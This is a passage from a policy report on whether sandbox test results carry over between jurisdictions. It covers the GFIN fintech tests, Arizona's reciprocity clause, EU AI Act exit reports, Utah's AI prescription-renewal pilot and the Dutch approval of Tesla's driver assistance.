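Licensing rules differed too. Some regulators accepted unauthorised firms into their sandboxes, while others required a firm to be authorised already or to have an authorised partner. A start-up could therefore be eligible in one country but not in another with the same product. Some products needed a kind of approval that the receiving authority had never given, so officials could not predict how much work a test would take.

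GFIN's 2022 report says in one place that firms had to satisfy every regulator they had chosen, and in another that more than one was enough. The FAQs support the more lenient version. The difference is large. If a firm applies to five regulators and each independently has a 60% chance of accepting it, all five will accept it only about 8% of the time, while at least two will do so about 91% of the time. Real decisions are not independent, since a half-finished product will probably fail everywhere, but a strict rule would still have lowered a firm's chances with each regulator it added. Some firms chose more than a dozen.

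Another seven firms dropped out while drawing up test plans in the second round. (GFIN's report gives the number as six, but nine firms started and two finished.) They either withdrew or failed to get the regulators' agreement. The regulators had not settled terms for confidentiality, data and staffing in advance, which caused delays. The Covid-19 pandemic also prevented in-person meetings.

Neither report says any firm was turned away because its product had harmed people or seemed likely to. Most applicants left before anyone had measured how their products affected customers in a second country, so the low take-up isn't evidence that these products would have been unsafe abroad.

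Safety concerns may still have contributed to these figures. Test plans had to include safeguards, so some failures at that stage could have come from disagreements about how to protect customers. GFIN doesn't list consumer rules as a separate reason, and it publishes none of the rejected plans. Requiring authorisation is also partly a safety measure, because it keeps out firms that nobody has vetted. But authorisation is a check on the firm, and it provides little evidence about whether a product that worked in Singapore would work in Bahrain.

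### The two live tests

Both live tests ran in the second half of 2021. In one, the securities regulators of Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec tried software from Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, on sample documents. The software reads companies' public disclosures and flags signs of fraud or impending crisis. All four regulators were provincial, so this "cross-border" test took place within one country.

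GFIN reports that the tool found probable warning signs and did in seconds what would take a forensic analyst several hours. It gives no figures for how many troubled companies the tool missed or how many healthy ones it flagged, so a regulator elsewhere would learn that Canadian officials found the software promising, but not how often it is right. The regulators also admitted that they should have settled the evaluation criteria earlier. Discussions about those criteria partway through the test led the company to turn its product into a tool for supervisors.

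In the second test, Business Reporting – Advisory Group, a Polish company, developed templates for financial firms to report on climate and other sustainability risks. The Bank of Lithuania led the test, with authorities from Bahrain, Bermuda, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The company produced versions for banks, insurers and investment firms. GFIN called the results promising, but the company planned further work to adapt the templates to particular countries.

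Neither product was a loan, an investment or a payment service for the public, probably because the entry rules favoured products that could do ordinary customers little direct harm. Most applications in the second round came from RegTech companies, and GFIN explains that many of the participating jurisdictions did not require such companies to hold a licence. The two successes show that regulators in different jurisdictions can run a test together, but they provide no evidence on whether a consumer product stays safe when it is used in another jurisdiction.

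Bedrock later drew on its experience to work with Australia's securities regulator on a tool for checking corporate disclosures, with an Australian government grant. This was new development work, and GFIN does not suggest that Australia accepted the Canadian test as proof that the tool worked.

The FCA's page on GFIN mentions no testing round after this one. The round required a lot of work from regulators, especially the lead ones, who had to coordinate firms and officials across many time zones. Some participants suggested limiting future rounds to a single theme so that they could plan their staffing.

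### Smaller groups and referral agreements

A group of similar countries might find joint testing easier. In March 2020, seven central banks, including those of Fiji, Samoa and Papua New Guinea, launched a regional sandbox to let firms treat the islands as one market. The World Bank thought proximity, similar economies and shared priorities would help, but it published its report too early to know whether they did.

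Two authorities can also work with each other directly. Thailand's central bank tested QR code payments in its own sandbox, then worked with central banks in countries including Cambodia, Japan and Singapore on a system for making these payments across borders. The product could be used abroad because the authorities built a shared system for it, which takes much more work than accepting an exit report.

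Most bilateral fintech agreements are much lighter. According to GFIN's founding consultation, a number of regulators had signed agreements to share information about innovation, and some of these also allowed referrals. In a referral, one regulator introduces a firm to the other, which helps the firm understand the local rules. The firm must still meet those rules and apply for any licence it needs.

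A referral can save a firm months of looking for the right official, but it is not a judgement about the product. Its value for safety depends on the information the first authority sends with it. The second authority can ask better questions if it receives complaint rates and the conditions of the test, but from only a name and a recommendation it learns little beyond the fact that the firm was once admitted to a sandbox.

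### Arizona's reciprocity clause

American states face the same problem on a smaller scale, because each has its own financial licences. Arizona created the first state fintech sandbox in 2018. The state's attorney general runs it, and firms may test for two years without the usual state licence. Under the Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope*, a test may normally involve up to 10,000 consumers, who in most cases must live in Arizona. A firm that shows it has enough capital and good risk management may serve up to 17,500.

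The reciprocity clause in the Arizona Legislature's *41-5611. Reporting requirements; monitoring; enforcement; agreements* lets the attorney general make agreements with other state, federal or foreign regulators. These agreements may allow Arizona's sandbox participants to operate elsewhere, and firms authorised elsewhere to count as sandbox participants in Arizona. The second provision is stronger because Arizona can decide whom to admit to its own market, but cannot permit anyone to lend in Nevada unless Nevada's law also allows it.

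Even if two states used the clause fully, they would recognise only a firm's right to take part in a test, not the test's result. A lender from Nevada would enter Arizona as a sandbox participant, presumably with the same limits on loans and customer numbers as a local start-up. This is a sensible precaution because Arizona would collect its own evidence about its own residents.

A search found only one agreement, between Arizona and Taiwan's financial regulator. Arizona's attorney general announced it in October 2018 in *Arizona Accepts First Participant into FinTech Sandbox*. Hamblin (2018) writes in *Taiwan and Arizona regulators sign FinTech co-operation agreement* that it covers referrals, shared information and possible joint projects. According to the official release, quoted by the law firm Orrick (2018), the agreement "may result in the opportunity" to test products in both markets.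 LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, also describes simultaneous testing as a hope for the future and mentions efforts towards a similar arrangement with the United Kingdom.

So Arizona seems to have used its power to make agreements only for an ordinary referral arrangement. The search found no agreement with another US state and no firm that entered a sandbox, in Arizona or elsewhere, through reciprocity. It may have missed some cases, although the Arizona Attorney General's Office promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to announce any agreements it makes.

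One reason may be a shortage of partners. In 2020 the World Bank listed state fintech sandboxes only in Arizona, Kentucky, Nevada and Utah. Reciprocity agreements have been proposed more widely than they have been used. ALEC's *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act*, a model bill for state legislators, for example, would have a state office propose them to other states with similar programmes. Arizona has limited time to try one, because its sandbox is due to close on 1 July 2028, according to GPEC, the Phoenix area's economic development council.

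## The EU AI Act: sandbox results recognised across borders without counting as approval

Arizona can share its sandbox only with regulators that agree to it, whereas the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, binds all 27 member states. It requires each of them to provide an AI sandbox, and taking part in one is supposed to have the same legal effect throughout the EU. These are regulatory sandboxes in the strict sense. A provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market, leaves with evidence it can use in any member state, but without permission to sell the system.

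### From sandbox plan to exit report

Article 57 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI* reproduces with its 2026 amendments, sets out the procedure. The provider and a national authority first agree on a sandbox plan covering the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The authority then supervises the work and advises the provider on complying with the law. It can suspend or end the test if it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can effectively reduce.

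Testing in real-world conditions is an optional part of the work. If it is included, the sandbox plan must contain a real-world testing plan that states the test's geographical area, population and period. The authority and the provider must also agree on specific safeguards for the people affected, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*.

When a provider's time in the sandbox ends, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. If the provider asks, the authority also supplies written proof of the activities completed successfully. The provider may use both documents in a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Many AI systems used in medical devices and recruitment are high-risk. Some providers may do the assessment themselves, while others need a notified body, usually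 a private company that a member state has designated to do it. Providers may also show the documents to market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market.

Participants who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act, but they remain liable for any damage the test does to other people.

### How much an exit report counts

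Under Article 57, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take exit reports and written proof "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". An assessor therefore can't ignore an exit report, but doesn't have to accept its conclusions. If a sandbox examined a system's documentation and human oversight arrangements but not its accuracy, a notified body could reasonably check the first two quickly and spend most of its time on accuracy.

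"Positively" is an odd word for a report that records serious incidents. An assessor may presumably still count those incidents against the system, because the duty is to speed up the assessment and the Act's safety requirements stay the same.

Article 58 requires the European Commission to write detailed rules ensuring that participation in any national sandbox "is mutually and uniformly recognised and carries the same legal effects across the Union". The Commission published its draft of these rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), on 2 December 2025. The recitals, which explain the purpose of an EU law but do not impose duties, include "mutual recognition of the results" as a reason for common rules. According to another recital, leaving a sandbox does not create a presumption of conformity (a legal assumption that the system complies with the Act), and neither taking part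 nor leaving counts as approval to put the system on the market.

These statements are compatible if recognition means that a Portuguese authority would give a Spanish exit report the same weight as a Portuguese one, since neither would be an approval. But this is much less than "mutual recognition of the results" suggests. The Act refers to recognising participation, and none of the draft's ten articles explains how one authority would recognise another's findings. In practice the arrangement is closest to reliance, since the assessor gives weight to someone else's work but makes its own decision.

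The Spanish test could still affect people in other countries through the conformity assessment. Once a high-risk system has passed that assessment, its provider can generally sell it throughout the EU, though cars follow separate approval law. If a notified body relies partly on the Spanish test, the system can go on sale in Finland without any Finnish official having read the exit report. The notified body may be the last outsider able to ask before then whether the Spanish results apply in Finland.

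### What the report must contain

The European Commission's draft lists the contents of an exit report. The final regulation may differ in detail.

| What the draft requires | What an authority elsewhere could learn |
|---|---|
| Types of activity successfully carried out, and the sector | Whether the sandbox included any testing |
| Legal requirements that the sandbox evaluated | Which parts of the law officials considered |
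| Whether the participant completed the project | Whether the work ended early |
| Main regulatory issues and their solutions, including any reusable tools or benchmarks | How officials interpreted the law, and perhaps a test to repeat locally |
| Serious incidents, if there were any | The worst known harms, but not how many people used the system |
| Best practices and lessons for similar cases | General advice |

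Nothing on the list requires the authority to state how many people took part, who they were, where the test happened, how closely staff supervised it or what the error rate was. Article 57 does require the exit report to cover results, so a conscientious authority could include all of this. But a report could satisfy every item in the table without giving another country the figures it needs to reweight the results for its own population. Even a statement that no serious incidents occurred would mean little without the number of users.

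Some of the missing information will be in the sandbox plan, since a real-world testing plan must describe the area and population. But the plan describes the people a firm intends to test its system on, who may differ from those who take part. Under the draft, the authority doesn't have to attach the plan to the exit report, and the provider is asked to identify anything in the plan that might be confidential.

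It may also be hard for other authorities to obtain the report. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, may read it if the provider agrees. It can be published only if both the provider and the national authority agree. Otherwise, authorities elsewhere will mostly see the reports that providers choose to show them, which are likely the favourable ones.

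Two safeguards partly protect against this selection effect. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, and these should cover incidents. Under the draft, a market surveillance authority checking a product already on sale may ask the sandbox authority for further information.

The draft makes follow-up by the sandbox authority voluntary. The stated purposes of follow-up are to judge whether participation was effective, to encourage AI innovation and uptake, and to inform the annual report. None of these requires anyone to count harm to users, and the lack of such a count was also the main gap in the evidence from the FCA's sandbox. Providers of high-risk systems will themselves have to carry out post-market monitoring, but that evidence comes only after the system is on sale.

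### What changed in the final rules

The Commission adopted the rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 and published them the next day. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, includes the recitals on its page *KI-forordningen* (2026). As in the draft, they call for mutual recognition of results and state that a sandbox gives neither approval nor a presumption of conformity. They now add that, because there is no such presumption, assessors should take exit reports positively into account. This repeats the duty in Article 57, so it clarifies the reports' status without giving them more legal force.

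Under the recitals, authorities should now apply any templates (standard documents for sandboxes) that the Board adopts, and may adjust them only where this is strictly necessary and they can justify it. The draft only required authorities to take the templates into account.

Another change is that authorities publishing exit reports or written proof should use at least one official language of the EU institutions, preferably one that many providers in other countries understand. One stated aim is to let authorities in other member states consider the main findings. This is an improvement for readers abroad, but the new recitals contain no recommendation that authorities describe the people or places in a test.

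### Which sandboxes are running

The original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 August 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026.

The first duties for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm ECIJA (2026). A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will give firms only four months to use it before then. A six-month test like those in the FCA's scheme would finish after the duties had begun.

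Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites an August 2025 count by the European Parliament's research service, in which only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. The count is more than a year old, so other countries may have opened sandboxes since. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems.

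Germany has so far simulated a sandbox. From May 2025 to March 2026, its federal network regulator, its data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse worked through the procedure using two start-ups as cases. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) describes one result as a roadmap showing how the AI Act fits with the EU's rules on medical devices. This should help officials run a real sandbox, but a simulation doesn't show how a product affects its users.

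A search found no case of a provider using an exit report in another member state. This is unsurprising because the duties for high-risk systems have not started, and few providers yet need the conformity assessment that a report is meant to speed up. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency published guidelines on complying with the Act that drew on experience from the country's sandbox (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A firm in any member state can use these to understand the law, but they are not evidence that any of the 12 systems is safe.

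The omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to set up a sandbox for the whole EU. It sets no date, but the law firm CMS, writing about the original proposal, expected the sandbox to operate from 2028. The sandbox would mainly cover two categories: AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that made the model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The first category excludes medical devices and other products covered by the EU's product safety laws.

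For high-risk systems in its remit, the AI Office will also be responsible for any conformity assessment that needs an outside assessor, though notified bodies will carry out the assessments. This should make it much easier for the assessor to get the sandbox records. It also raises Allen's worry about officials who start to promote the firms they have helped.

### Choosing the most lenient sandbox

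Deirdre Ahern, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that differences in how countries run their sandboxes could undermine the scheme. She warns that the Act may come to be interpreted differently from country to country, and that firms might then practise "sandbox arbitrage", choosing whichever sandbox suits them best.

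The rules give firms an incentive to choose an easy authority. Participation is voluntary, start-ups normally pay nothing, and any provider within the scope of the Act can apply. Article 58 gives authorities flexibility in how they run their sandboxes, but the results must have the same legal effects across the EU. A document from an easy authority therefore has the same legal status as one from a demanding authority.

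The protection from fines makes a lenient authority even more attractive, because a provider that follows its guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for doing so. If this protection applies in every member state, as the phrase "same legal effects" suggests, one authority's mistake could shield a provider from fines in countries whose authorities interpret the law more strictly.

There are reasons to doubt that many firms will do this. A notified body can ask for more evidence if a report is thin, so a firm that avoids hard questions in the sandbox may face them later. Many firms also join a sandbox to find out what the law requires, and an authority with few experts is poorly placed to tell them. Firms have had little opportunity to choose so far, so Ahern's argument remains a plausible prediction without a documented case.

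The problem becomes more serious as assessors give more weight to exit reports. If they give the reports very little weight, firms gain almost nothing by choosing a lenient sandbox, but careful firms also gain little from a good report. If they give them a lot, it matters much more that every authority is strict enough.

The Commission is responding to this problem by making sandboxes more alike. Common selection criteria and templates should make it harder for an authority to skip a step and easier for an assessor to see what the authority examined. But authorities using the same template can still differ greatly in how carefully they complete it and whether they have enough staff.

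Joint sandboxes, which two or more member states set up under an agreement, deal with this better. A small country can draw on a larger one's expertise, and officials from both can watch the same test. On 4 December 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), it encourages cross-border sandboxes and agreements on how authorities will divide responsibility. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) acknowledges that the Commission's proposal for the recommendation looked modest and non-binding, but argues that it could help build a shared European innovation culture.

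### The same rules for different populations

Templates and joint sandboxes mostly address differences between authorities. Suppose Spanish and Finnish officials are equally strict, use the same template and interpret the Act identically. A Spanish company uses calls from Seville to test a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Finnish officials could trust the exit report completely and still not know how well the system understands Finnish, or whether its rankings make sense where an ambulance takes an hour to arrive.

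A joint sandbox would help with this only if the test included callers from both countries, which the rules do not require. The Act lets a member state meet its obligation by joining an existing sandbox, provided this gives an "equivalent level of national coverage". Coverage here seems to mean that the country's firms can apply. Finland could share Spain's sandbox without any Finnish residents taking part in a test.

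The Act does address local populations outside its sandbox rules. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to take account of the geographical setting where the provider intends it to be used, as far as its purpose requires. The provider of the emergency system would therefore need suitable evidence for Finland before selling it there. An exit report could supply some of that evidence, or show that it was missing, but only if the authority had recorded whose calls the provider used.

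The tests developed in a sandbox may be more useful abroad than the results. Under the European Commission's draft, authorities must publish benchmarks and testing tools from their sandboxes if these have proved relevant to compliance and publication does not infringe intellectual property rights. Finnish officials could run the method used in Seville on Finnish calls. They would have to translate the instructions and decide again which calls count as urgent, but this would give them an error rate for their own callers.

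## Utah's AI sandbox: automated prescription renewals and the question of other states

The EU requires each member state to provide an AI sandbox, while American states can choose whether to have one. Utah has used its sandbox to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Utah's program is a regulatory sandbox in the strict sense. The state has published the contract and some early results.

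Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes state rules for a named company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions.

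### What the agreement allows

Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed their contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The contract is the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed despite its title. In it, the Division promises not to penalise Doctronic for letting software do work that Utah reserves for licensed professionals. It makes a similar promise to clinicians who are named as the prescriber on a renewal without having dealt with the patient. Legally, these promises are close to a no-action letter, and the contract states that it is not an endorsement or approval.

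The service is for Utah residents who already have a prescription from a licensed provider. It can renew 192 medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or change a dose. The list includes vitamin E, antidepressants, birth control, the blood thinner apixaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, but excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

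The contract reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, Doctronic's doctors check every decision before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks.

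Later accounts of the phases differ. Nonalgorithmic describes a first phase of 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would be a much larger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If that is correct, doctors would review about 100 of the next 1,000 cases instead of all of them.

Doctronic must send the office monthly figures on how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of those requests doctors reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed with the software. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients it becomes aware of. It must give the office a written report on harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the agreement's end. A regulator elsewhere would learn more from these figures than from the minimum contents of an EU exit report, although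 here too the company writes the final report.

Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must cover claims against the office and the Division that arise from the pilot. The contract has no insurance clause, but Nonalgorithmic reports that the company carries malpractice insurance.

The agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. A search found no announcement of an extension, but on 1 December Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running under an agreement.

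### Results so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It did not say how many renewals this covered. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the software, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

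In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages without case counts, and warns that the sample was small. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those cases agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the software did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

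If the 97% refers to all recommended renewals and the 69% to all the other requests, 100 typical requests would divide roughly as follows.

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Don't renew | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Don't renew | Doctor thought this too cautious | 9 |

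The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and both doctors could agree on the wrong answer.

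In the latest figures, which cover January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from an investigation by KUER, a Utah radio station, which used data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic doesn't explain what happened to the other requests. Some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list.

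Two doctors both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. The total number they reviewed is missing. The rate would be about 2% if they reviewed 600 renewals, but about 0.6% if they reviewed 2,317.

Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events. By the rule of three, 600 renewals without harm would be compatible with a true rate of harm of up to one in 200. Even that limit could be too low, because the company only has to report harm it learns of. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so for most of this period the record reflects the software and a doctor working together.

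### Doctors' objections and the replies

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. TechTarget reports that they asked the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription can mean adjusting the dose and checking for side effects or new drug interactions. The American College of Physicians (ACP) added that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

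State officials replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that human doctors were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase and that the software could not handle controlled substances. The state could also change or cancel the pilot depending on the reports, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about what would happen when doctors stopped checking first. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

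A more specific objection is that the software may lack the data it needs to renew some drugs safely. Patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, need blood tests to use it safely. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to test results or doctors' notes. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) makes a similar point about lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, because the software can't measure a patient's blood pressure as the pharmacist can.

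Doctronic argues that automated renewals should be compared with how renewals normally work. In its proposal to the state, the company says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the medicine. The office made a similar comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), weighing the case for requiring access to health records against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

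This is a strong argument, and researchers could have tested it in the pilot by sending some requests through the ordinary route and comparing the errors, delays and missed doses. The published results include no such comparison, so they can't show whether the service is safer than what patients had before.

Jaiswal and colleagues also worry about who is responsible for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service deny that there is a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The state's contract preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms could make those remedies hard to use. The contract also exempts the system from the usual requirement to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it, which could make it harder to prove what went wrong.

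### What Utah has changed

The office set up a joint working group with the board and began an independent review of Doctronic's results. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are doing the review. In October the state approved three more health pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that this time the state included outside evaluators from the start.

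On 24 November the office published a draft law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider judging the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the power to reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs or checking them afterwards doesn't count. Only the first phase of the Doctronic pilot meets this definition.

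Systems that act without such review could operate in Utah only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue the company that controls the system as they would a health care provider. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office is still asking for comments.

### Interest from other states

Doctronic plans to expand beyond Utah. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had talked to regulators in Arizona, and named Texas and Wyoming as states with similar schemes for relaxing rules. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as having active sandboxes. This does not establish that any of these states has accepted Utah's results, copied the agreement or begun its own test of automated renewals.

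The agreement does not automatically extend to other states. It covers Utah residents and pharmacists licensed in Utah, and Doctronic can't transfer its protection to another company without the office's consent. Unlike Arizona's fintech law, the agreement has no reciprocity clause. Another state would have to relax its own rules to allow the system, though it could use Utah's agreement as a template.

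Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law still applies. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. If the agency did intervene, it could disrupt the service in every state at once.

Senator Bill Cassidy has published a draft bill that would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. This would give companies a reason to offer such systems nationally, but it would not make one state's sandbox results valid in another.

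### What Utah's data could support elsewhere

A second state would need to know how its own conditions differ from Utah's.

| Difference | How it could change the risk | What to ask Utah for |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Older patients may take more medicines and need more blood tests | Results by age, illness and drug |
| Pharmacy records | If a dose change is missing from the records, the software may renew the old dose | How often records were incomplete or wrong |
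| Licensing law | The state may require a doctor's approval, or keep duties that Utah waived | Separate results for each phase |
| Access to a doctor | Patients whom the software refers may have nobody to see | What happened to patients without a completed renewal |

Much of this is missing from the published results. The office and Doctronic agreed to begin with core safety figures and study effects on particular groups of patients later. That order is reasonable for a pilot, but it means another state cannot reweight the results to match its own population.

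Suppose, with invented rates, that doctors reject 1% of the software's renewals for simple medicines and 10% for medicines that need blood tests. If 80% of renewals are for simple medicines, doctors reject 2.8% overall, close to the 3% that Doctronic's figure implies. In a state where only half are for simple medicines, they would reject 5.5%. Utah's published average is consistent with these invented rates.

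The software may also change before it reaches another state. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its refusals too cautious. Some of those extra approvals would probably be mistakes, so results from the cautious version would be weak evidence of how often the new one wrongly approves a renewal.

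Utah's data suggest that the software can collect a history and reach a decision that the company's doctors usually accept. That is a good enough reason for another state to try it with a doctor approving every renewal. The data don't support skipping that phase, because Utah collected most of its evidence while a doctor had to authorise each prescription.

A second state could improve on Utah's test at little cost by using doctors who don't work for Doctronic and having them decide before seeing the software's answer. It should also test enough people in each group of medicines. Utah's list has nine groups, so 250 patients spread evenly would be about 28 per group. Even with no serious errors among those 28, the true error rate for a group such as blood thinners could be as high as about 10%. With 250 patients in every group and still no serious errors, that upper limit would fall to 1.2%.

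## Tesla's driver assistance: a Dutch provisional approval accepted by other countries

Eleven European countries have accepted a Dutch provisional type approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software. A provisional type approval is a temporary permission for vehicle technology that existing rules do not fully allow, and this one followed more than 18 months of supervised testing. Authorities elsewhere had to judge whether evidence reviewed by Dutch officials was good enough for their own roads. They would face the same decision with a sandbox result, although this approval did not come from a sandbox under the AI Act.

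Tesla first sold the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. Sensors check that they do. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved the system, the driver remains responsible.

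### How Article 39 works

A new vehicle system must normally comply with the EU's technical rules before anyone can sell it. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's vehicle approval law, makes an exception for new technology that conflicts with those rules. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe and as good for the environment as the current rules require. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport and communications agency, explained the procedure in June while deciding whether to accept the Dutch approval.

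Tesla needed the exception for several reasons. Existing rules allow hands-off assistance only on motorways. Tesla's software may also match its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. And the rules deal with separate functions, such as steering and speed control, while Tesla uses a single system for all of them.

A national authority can grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other member states may then recognise it or wait. Meanwhile, the European Commission puts the request to the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where every member state has a vote. Approval requires a qualified majority of at least 15 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the vote succeeds, the approval becomes valid in all 27 member states, including any that voted against it. Ford used Article 39 for its hands-off motorway system,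 BlueCruise.

Countries that recognize the approval early do so case by case, but a successful vote would make recognition close to automatic. According to Traficom, the Commission would then have to spend about two years adapting the general rules to the new technology, and every manufacturer could use the technology after that.

The legal test requires equivalent safety, so a system can pass without making the roads safer. RDW has said that correct use of Tesla's system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". That claim requires stronger evidence than the approval does.

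### From the Dutch tests to a possible EU vote

Tesla and RDW began a joint test programme about 18 months before the final review, RDW said in response to a Tesla announcement. In late 2025, Tesla said approval could come as early as February 2026. RDW replied that Tesla would first have to show that the system was safe, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Regulator Tempers Tesla's EU FSD Ambitions, Sets February 2026 Safety Test*. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported the approval for Reuters on 10 April.

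| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 April | RDW grants the provisional approval |
| By the end of May | Lithuania recognises it, followed by Estonia |
| 10 June | Belgium and Denmark recognise it |
| October | Latvia becomes the tenth EU country to allow the system, counting the Netherlands |
| 3 November | RDW approves a new name and lower speed settings |
| 10 November | Finland recognises the approval |
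| Mid-November | Italy's endorsement brings the total to 12 |
| 15 December | The committee may vote |

The committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. Its December meeting has moved from the 1st to the 7th and then to the 15th, according to Faisal (2026), *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, has been the most persistent critic of the approval. On 1 December, its *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote on the 15th only as possible.

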